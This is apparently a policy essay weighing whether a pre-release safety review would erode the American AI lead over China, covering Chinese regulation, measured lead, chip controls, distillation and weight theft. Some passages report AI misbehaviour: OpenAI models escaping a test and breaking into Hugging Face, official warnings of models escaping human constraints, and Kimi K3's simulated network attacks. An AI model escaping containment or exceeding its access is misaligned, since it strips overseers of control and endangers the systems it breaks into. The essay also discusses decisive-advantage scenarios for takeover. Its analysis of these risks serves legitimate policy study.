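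The Chinese industry's speed under government review is good evidence against the broadest version of the competition argument, that any power to block a release cripples an industry. It is much weaker evidence about a review for catastrophic risks. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) describes a similar institutional pattern in the two countries but notes that China's system is closely tied to censorship. A review for catastrophic risks can require weeks of expert attacks on a model's safeguards, while a check for forbidden opinions does not. The Chinese industry's speed therefore does not show how much those weeks would slow developers.

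The industry might also have moved faster without the system. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. Chan blames shortages of chips and money. Filing rules may have added to the gap, but there is no comparable group of unregulated Chinese developers to measure their effect against.

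Beijing has also tried to limit how much its rules slow developers. An early draft of the 2023 rules would have required all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls. Chinese developers relied heavily on foreign internet data, and the requirement would have set them back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Officials relaxed it before the rules took effect. This suggests that review and speed coexist in China partly because the government backed down when they conflicted. American lawmakers could make similar adjustments, but if they refused, they could not assume their law would do as little harm.

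On the evidence so far, the second premise is false for consumer chatbots, because Chinese companies face a wait and a possible veto that American companies do not. The premise is largely true, as of December 2026, for research on frontier models and for tests of what those models can do.

### Safety policy since 2025

That could change, since Chinese officials have become more concerned about catastrophic risks. In September 2025 TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The framework grades AI systems by their intelligence and the scale of their use, and recommends circuit breakers that let people stop them. But it is only guidance, and companies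 can ignore it.

Binding law changed less. The revised Cybersecurity Law contains a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. According to a later issue of the newsletter, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, which is unsurprising if the official filing tests do not cover that risk.

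Beijing moved faster on harms that were easier to see. Binding rules on AI companions were in force by July 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes plans for standards on AI agents, including limits on their autonomy.

The official tone changed over the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, treated the incident as evidence that loss of control is a real risk, but rejected any halt to AI development. It criticised the European Union for rules that hold back innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety. In September TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, and the regulator warned about loss of control and AI's contribution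 to biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the innovation department at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation. Wang promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from data and computing power to its use, the news site ifeng reported. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods to reduce the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes where they could experiment under looser rules.

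The announcement resembles American transparency laws more than a system of federal testing. Wang did not say that developers would have to submit models for an examination of catastrophic risks before release. The business magazine Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI. The planning agency had promised in July to speed up such a law.

*Qiushi* went much further two weeks later, in a long essay on global AI governance by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. American developers who call for regulation have given much the same warning.

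But these sentences are a small part of the essay. Qing Yuan devotes more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and unnamed countries' unilateral export controls. An extract on the journal's website recommends red lines and continued human control over AI, but also room for industry to experiment. It suggests that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss human extinction openly, but weak evidence that Beijing will make its developers wait for safety tests.

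If Beijing wanted such tests, it could introduce them quickly. Hogue-Spears argues that officials would need new standards but no new legal theory. They could require companies to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities in the existing filing, make them file again after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and set conditions on who may use the model. The CAC would still need examiners who could check the claims, and China has some of this expertise. AI Safety in China reports that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how Concordia AI has tracked cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers around the world since 2025.

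Some Chinese companies have become more careful without a law requiring it. Concordia AI's newsletter reports that the company behind the GLM models released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Kimi's maker restricted the model's use for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance set up a new safety department. The companies lose some speed by taking these steps, but can reverse them whenever competition gets tougher.

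### Adoption or superintelligence

The competition argument is most alarming if Beijing is trying to build superhuman AI before the United States does, but its published plans emphasize other goals. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for national policy, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 contains a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology more than one smarter than people.

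According to the business outlet Caijing, Wang also said on 3 November that practical use should drive innovation, and gave priority to dangerous or tedious work such as mining, working at height and emergency rescue. The government is also building centres to test AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to strengthen many industries with AI rather than to build AGI. Chan sees China competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

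Official plans are weak evidence about secret ambitions, since a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage might not announce it. Spending and the control of chips are harder to hide. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend $53 billion on it over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's planned annual spending.

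Graylin and Rosenwasser find their clearest evidence in the chip market. When Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. They conclude that a country trying to maximise its AI capability above all else would have taken the H200.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it was not desperate to move fast. But a government preparing for a long contest might also accept worse models for a few years in return for a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off. Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. The refusal is therefore better evidence about how soon Beijing expects AI to become decisive than about whether it wants to lead.

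*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, takes a darker view, arguing that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power rivalry. This is compatible with the emphasis on adoption, since a government can use AI in factories, surveillance and weapons at the same time. Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. These uses can make an adversary dangerous even without superintelligence, and they do not require a race to build it first.

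Several developers are more ambitious than the government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI. Chinese scientists disagree about how to do it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to the subject, doubts that ever larger language models will lead there and believes that general AI must be able to act in the physical world. If Zhu is wrong, a Chinese company could still pursue AGI by building larger language models, as American companies do, with whatever chips it can get. Even if the government did not share that goal, it would only have to leave the company alone, as the rules on research currently do.

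### How quickly Beijing's priorities could change

Rohit Krishnan, who disputed Scott Alexander's low estimate of the cost of safety rules, has also warned that Beijing's priorities could change quickly. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has already swung between control and growth since 2017, as leaders changed their view of the country's technological and economic position. The retreat over training data in 2023 looks like one such swing, since it came soon after ChatGPT showed what American companies could do.

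If Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they feel behind and tighten them when they feel secure, American policy could influence how strictly China regulates AI. A large American breakthrough might lead Beijing to forgo safety requirements it would otherwise have adopted, while a modest American delay might make Chinese leaders more comfortable with regulation. Both effects are speculative, but proponents of the competition argument usually treat Chinese policy as fixed.

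Beijing increasingly seems to see AI as a strategic asset. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. In July the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and new export controls on AI followed in October. Over the summer, contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the talk of restrictions reflected fear of unsafe AI or of losing valuable technology.

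Graham Webster of Stanford University writes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that open-weight releases attract talent, investment and goodwill, and that companies short of chips struggle to serve large numbers of users themselves. The releases also put pressure on American competitors' prices. Concordia AI does not expect the October controls to end open-weight releases. If Beijing kept its best models at home and pooled the country's chips in one project, the case that it had joined a race for superintelligence would be much stronger. Leaders could order such a project quickly, but doing so would not increase the country's supply of chips.

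## How large the American lead is and whether review could close it

According to the more careful measurements from 2026, the best public American models are about four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Other estimates range from about five weeks to a year. A 30-day review would use up most of a five-week lead but only a twelfth of a year-long one, so whether the lead is small enough for delay to matter depends partly on which estimate is right.

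### How researchers measure the lead

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding the American model that performs about as well as today's best Chinese model and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends on which tests they use. CAISI examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, and two of them used unpublished tasks. Companies can tune a model to public tests, so unpublished tasks are a better guide to how it will handle new work.

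News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent early in the year. These percentages cannot be converted directly into months, and they shrink when the tests become too easy. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of contest mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On hacking challenges the scores were 32 and 71 per cent, and on rewriting software in another programming language, 44 and 78.

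To combine easy and hard tests, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. Two models can differ this much even when their scores on a popular index are only a few per cent apart.

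On a similar combined index from the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Even on a single index, the estimated lag can depend on how it is calculated. In early 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap of 8 points. But it also calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take seven months. If the frontier has just jumped, counting back to the release of a matching closed model gives a shorter lag than dividing the gap by the long-run rate of progress.

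### The dispute over Kimi K3

The methods' estimates differed most for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, a week after the general release of GPT-5.6. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat the strongest version of GPT-5.6 on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, which suggested that China had almost caught up. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objected that the benchmarks included no tests of hacking, biology or long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. Using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI's method gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

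In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks, describing its scores as exceptionally strong but its behaviour as somewhat brittle. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but government tests of hacking ability also suggest that the benchmark scores overstate the model's ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

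Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The two institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone gives it a way in. A Chinese model can therefore be several months behind and still be dangerous.

| Estimate | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Combined index | 7 months on average |
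| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Combined tests, some unpublished | 8 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily, October 2026 | Expert judgement | 2 to 3 months |

The lead also differs by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, level with an American model from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of six months. In hacking, it was level with an American model from February, a lag of four months. More recent judgements also vary. In November, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an article for the Hoover Institution. Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months is higher than most of the measurements.

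### Unreleased models

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but the best American models sometimes stay inside the company for months. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, although it may not have been the final version. Selected partners got it on 7 April. The public had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about as highly. For those 105 days, comparisons of public models understated what Anthropic could use in its own research. Chinese companies may also have better models in-house, and outsiders don't know how the two countries' unreleased models compare.

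The estimated lead is larger looking forwards than looking backwards. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese developers reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. This estimate is more useful for judging how long defenders have to fix their systems, but it is a forecast that assumes Chinese progress continues at its recent pace.

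Government restrictions can also make the lead look smaller than it is. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models while the legal position was uncertain. A review law would also widen the gap between the public lead and the real one. American companies test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of the lead. If so, the measured lead already reflects the time spent on voluntary tests, and a mandatory review that replaced some of them would not add that time again.

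### Compute

Some analysts think that measuring the American lead in months of model performance misses its main advantage, which is compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still have far more compute. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index, and the American advantage in compute remains large. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at nine to one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, but warns that this lead is fragile because of electricity limits, permitting and local opposition.

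A country can have a large advantage in chips but only a small lead in models, because training one excellent model takes far fewer chips than running millions of copies of it. If the models were equally good, a country with nine times the compute could still put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy or armed forces, and a safety review would not reduce the number of chips it has.

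Parrack also estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. If American developers worked almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown steadily, but most measurements of the lead in 2026 were close to the average since 2023 or below it. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers have been making up the difference by learning from American ones. The past may also be a poor guide to the future lead, because Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

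Parrack considers the objection that the American advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with each other. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China and split it equally among five developers, each would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project.

### What a delay does to a seven-month lead

Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. If a law held back each American frontier model for 30 days while its developer worked on the next one, the lead in publicly released models would fall to six months and stay there, because the delays would not accumulate.

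A slowdown in development reduces the lead for as long as it lasts. If dealing with examiners makes American developers 5 per cent slower and Chinese developers keep their pace, the Americans make 11.4 months of progress in a year and lose 0.6 months of their lead. At that rate, a seven-month lead would run out in almost 12 years. If developers had to stop for a month after every four months of work, they would be 20 per cent slower and lose 2.4 months a year.

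| Effect of review | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day wait before each release | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 per cent slower development | 6.4 months | 5.2 months | 4 months |
| Both | 5.4 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| One-month halt after every four months of work | 4.6 months | China slightly ahead | China 5 months ahead |

These figures assume that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If so, the third premise is a weak objection to a 30-day review of releases but a strong one to a review that stops development or has no deadline. It is also stronger if the lead is much shorter than seven months. On the Artificial Analysis index, a 30-day delay would have erased most of the American lead over Kimi K3. But a lead that small could disappear with the next Chinese release even if the United States had no review.

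### When delays add up

Even a review that applies only to release can slow development, because sales of one model help pay for the next. A new model delayed by a month loses a month of extra income. If its successor is also a month late, the model remains the company's best for as long as it would have without review, so most of the loss happens only once. But if a Chinese competitor makes each American model obsolete as early as it would have without review, every model has a shorter commercial life. The loss then recurs, and the company can buy fewer chips.

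AI-assisted research is a more important reason delays might add up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute lets developers run more experiments and find better methods, and that this cycle will speed up as models do more of the research. If so, a developer that cannot use its newest model in-house will build the next one more slowly.

Suppose a new model makes a company's research 25 per cent faster than the old one did. If a law keeps the company from using it for 30 days, the company loses about six days of work, or 24 days a year if it finishes four such models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 15 days per wait, or two months a year. The same waiting period therefore sets the company back further as AI gets better at research.

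Rapid progress also makes each month of lead more valuable. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means American models can do tasks 3.4 times as long as Chinese ones can. A one-month delay would reduce that to 2.8 times, which is still a clear advantage.

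The overall lag may also be a poor guide to how much AI helps Chinese researchers. Kimi K3 was at the frontier, together with Fable 5, in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Better code reduces the computing time each experiment needs, which is particularly useful to a company that is short of chips.

### Chip controls

American chip policy can change the lead by more than a 30-day review would. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences that limit Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. Until then, these companies could rent advanced Nvidia processors abroad without importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German technology site, puts the licence threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. It also cites a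 report that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The sources are anonymous, and the estimate for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. But even half of Moonshot's expected delay would be three times as long as a 30-day review.

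Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Licensing foreign data centres does not stop smugglers from bringing chips into China. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. This is an optimistic estimate from a company that would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Still, China has little capacity to make replacement chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

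Controls may also push Chinese developers to make better use of the chips they have. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Around major American policy changes, including new chip controls, programmers made about 0.14 more copies per project a week of Chinese language-model projects to work on, compared with 0.01 more for American projects. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The study found a correlation and does not show that the controls caused these changes, and copying code does not mean building a frontier model. But anyone who expects chip controls to make up for a slower American pace should allow for some adaptation by Chinese developers.

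### Distillation

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, in which they have a stronger model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then train their own model on the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation lets a developer with few chips train on answers it would otherwise have to work out itself. It cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities, and the researchers warned that relying on it could stifle original work.

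*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on the output of American models. The agencies described it as targeted and on an industrial scale. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had answered similar complaints by defending distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems.

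The two governments' positions rest partly on a dispute about why the gap has narrowed. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Analysts quoted by Osmonbekov also point to efficiency. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. This fits the American account but is weak evidence for it, because catching up is easier than discovering something new even without copying.

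The recent delays in China are better evidence that distillation matters. One of The Business Times' sources said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot switched to those models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Two companies that guard against distillation can therefore slow a Chinese developer, but they cannot stop it while other American companies leave their models open to copying.

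### Theft of model weights

A thief who steals a model's weights (its parameters) gets the whole model without having to imitate its answers. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or research secrets overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Theft of the newest American model could erase a seven-month lead in models at once, seven times the effect of a 30-day review.

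Theft would not wipe out the American advantage in chips. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals both finished models and research secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little compute. The project's *Why America Wins* reports that many readers thought this underestimated China. The scenario is a set of informed guesses, but its reasoning holds for at least a while, because a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model widely and to train a better one.

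### Whether review could protect the lead

Review might slow China as well as the United States, because Chinese developers cannot distil an American model until it is released. Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on learning from new American releases. If those releases come 30 days later, Chinese developers are delayed by about 15 days, and the seven-month public lead shrinks to six and a half months instead of six. If all their progress depended on American releases, the public lead would not shrink at all. American officials who blame distillation for most of China's progress therefore have less reason than others to fear a short delay.

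This benefit is limited because the delay protects a new model for only a month, after which it goes on sale and Chinese developers can start copying it. During that month they can keep distilling older models, and a partner with early access might leak the new model's answers. Safeguards like those that delayed GLM-5.5 work for as long as a model is available and do not keep paying customers away. If Congress wants to protect the lead from distillation, requiring such safeguards from every frontier developer makes more sense than delaying releases, especially now that Moonshot has found other American models to learn from.

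A review law could do more to prevent theft, but only if its security requirements applied long before release. Mythos Preview was already useful enough to steal when Anthropic's staff began working with it in February, more than three months before the public release of Fable 5. Review can also create risks if examiners store copies of models less securely than the developers do, but examiners often do not need copies. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' cloud services and downloaded only the open-weight Chinese models.

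Security rules also take up engineers' time, so they help the United States compete only if they prevent enough theft. If a theft would erase the full seven-month lead and the rules slow development by 5 per cent, they must cut the yearly chance of a successful theft by about nine percentage points to make up for the delay. If the thief's limited compute means that a theft would erase only half the lead, they must cut it by about 17 points. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that chance. Parrack suggests that deliberately slower development would give companies time to improve security, and that the American advantage in compute is large enough to allow this. That advantage depends on the chip controls remaining effective while the companies improve their security.

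## What being ahead is worth

A lead of about seven months is worth protecting only if a country can do something valuable with that time. The fourth premise is that being ahead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage, but people who make the competition argument rarely say what the advantage is. They may mean having the best model at a given moment, having the most users, or becoming so powerful that no rival can ever catch up. Review affects each of these differently.

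### What winning can mean

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics describes three AI races in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026): for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. A country can win one while losing another, and none has an obvious end. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line in its May 2026 paper on AI leadership by 2028. It considers model capability the most important part of the contest. Yet in the paper's pessimistic scenario, Chinese models are still slightly behind American ones, and China gains ground by putting its models to use faster.

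The best model can bring benefits even if the lead is short. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A review before public release does little to reduce this kind of benefit, because the developer, its partners and the government can use the model during the review. But a law that restricts training or internal use can delay the model itself.

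China is competing hard for users. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing expects AI dominance to depend on more than having the strongest model, and so favours cheap, open-weight systems that other countries can adopt. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many developers' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That probably overstates their share of the whole market, because businesses still use them less than closed models. American developers lost this share while no federal law required them to wait for a safety review, so price and the freedom to run a model on one's own machines are likelier explanations than regulation.

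The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "decisive strategic advantage" familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Amadori and colleagues cite a definition of it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination", which is far more than a large market share. Bostrom calls one possible result a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The leader would have to be able to stop every rival from catching up, but it would not have to conquer anyone.

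| What winning means | Effect of a review before public release | Effect of limits on training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Having the best model | Customers wait, but the developer and the government can use it | The model arrives later for everyone |
| Having the most users and setting standards | Sales and adoption start later | New products arrive later |
| Holding a decisive strategic advantage | Little direct effect if the decisive work happens before release | Could change who gets there first if the lead is shorter than the delay |

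### From months of lead to lasting power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a decisive lead in June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast. Spelled out, the argument in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* has five steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, so a few months' lead becomes a large gap in ability.
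2. The leader uses its superhuman AI to invent weapons decades ahead of its rivals'.
3. It builds these weapons in large numbers, or finds some that work in small numbers, such as cyberweapons.
4. It disables its rivals' nuclear forces, so they can no longer deter it.
5. It uses its superiority to keep them from catching up.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a lead in military technology. The American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was.

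At ten times the normal pace, however, a seven-month lead equals only about six years of ordinary progress. To produce a gap of 20 to 30 years in seven months, technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that a lead of only months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. Even then, a one-month delay would shrink a 20-year gap to about 17 years, and it would put China ahead only if the American lead were already less than a month.

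It is harder to show that better weapons would protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The leading country would need to be very confident of success before attacking, because a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities.

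The leading country would also have to be willing to use force or credibly threaten it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Superintelligence might give its owner more options than a small stock of atomic bombs did, including ways to disable a rival's projects without killing anyone. But a four-year nuclear monopoly did not produce lasting dominance, so a lead of a few months would need some additional mechanism to last.

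Anthropic describes a slower mechanism, in which American success attracts talent and allies, and a larger market funds further progress. In its optimistic scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the United States uses this time to shape international norms and gain leverage over Beijing. These advantages could be very valuable without amounting to world domination. But the scenario assumes the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, which is roughly two to three times the present lead.

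Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead partly so that the United States can use some of it for safety. He suggests that developers might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, which would be impossible with a two-month lead. He also worries that China could steal American models and then overtake a country slowed by "unreasonable regulation". His argument supports protecting the lead, but it gives no reason to reject a short review that works.

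### Adoption and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the emphasis on being first is mistaken. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which transforms an economy only as ordinary businesses learn to use it. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan and concludes that technological leadership depends less on inventing something first than on spreading it widely.

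Economic growth supports geopolitical and military influence. In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted under the title *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity took four decades after the first dynamo to raise American productivity, because engineers still had to develop complementary technologies. He calls this a "diffusion marathon". If AI takes even ten years to spread through the economy, a country that gets each new model a month late loses very little.

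Ding gave the US Senate more evidence for his view in 2023. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he cited an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also split a 2020 innovation index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China's average world ranking for invention was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but for diffusion it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He concluded that American regulation would not let China race ahead.

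Some of this is out of date. Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind, but most measurements in 2026 put the gap at less than a year. The diffusion rankings are older still, and they cover technology in general. By October 2026 many observers assumed that China was ahead in adopting AI, although Chorzempa doubted that it was as far ahead as they thought.

The comparison with electricity may also fail because AI spreads as software. Anthropic expects a government to put new abilities in hacking or drone coordination to military use within weeks. AI might also do some of the complementary inventing that took people decades after the first dynamo. Ding says his claim is about economic competition and has less bearing on military power, though he notes that an armed force can be the first to have a weapon but slow to equip all its units with it and train them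 to use it.

If Ding is right, lawmakers who worry about China should be especially careful with rules on businesses that use AI. A requirement that discouraged thousands of hospitals and factories from adopting AI could do more damage than a month's review of a few frontier models.

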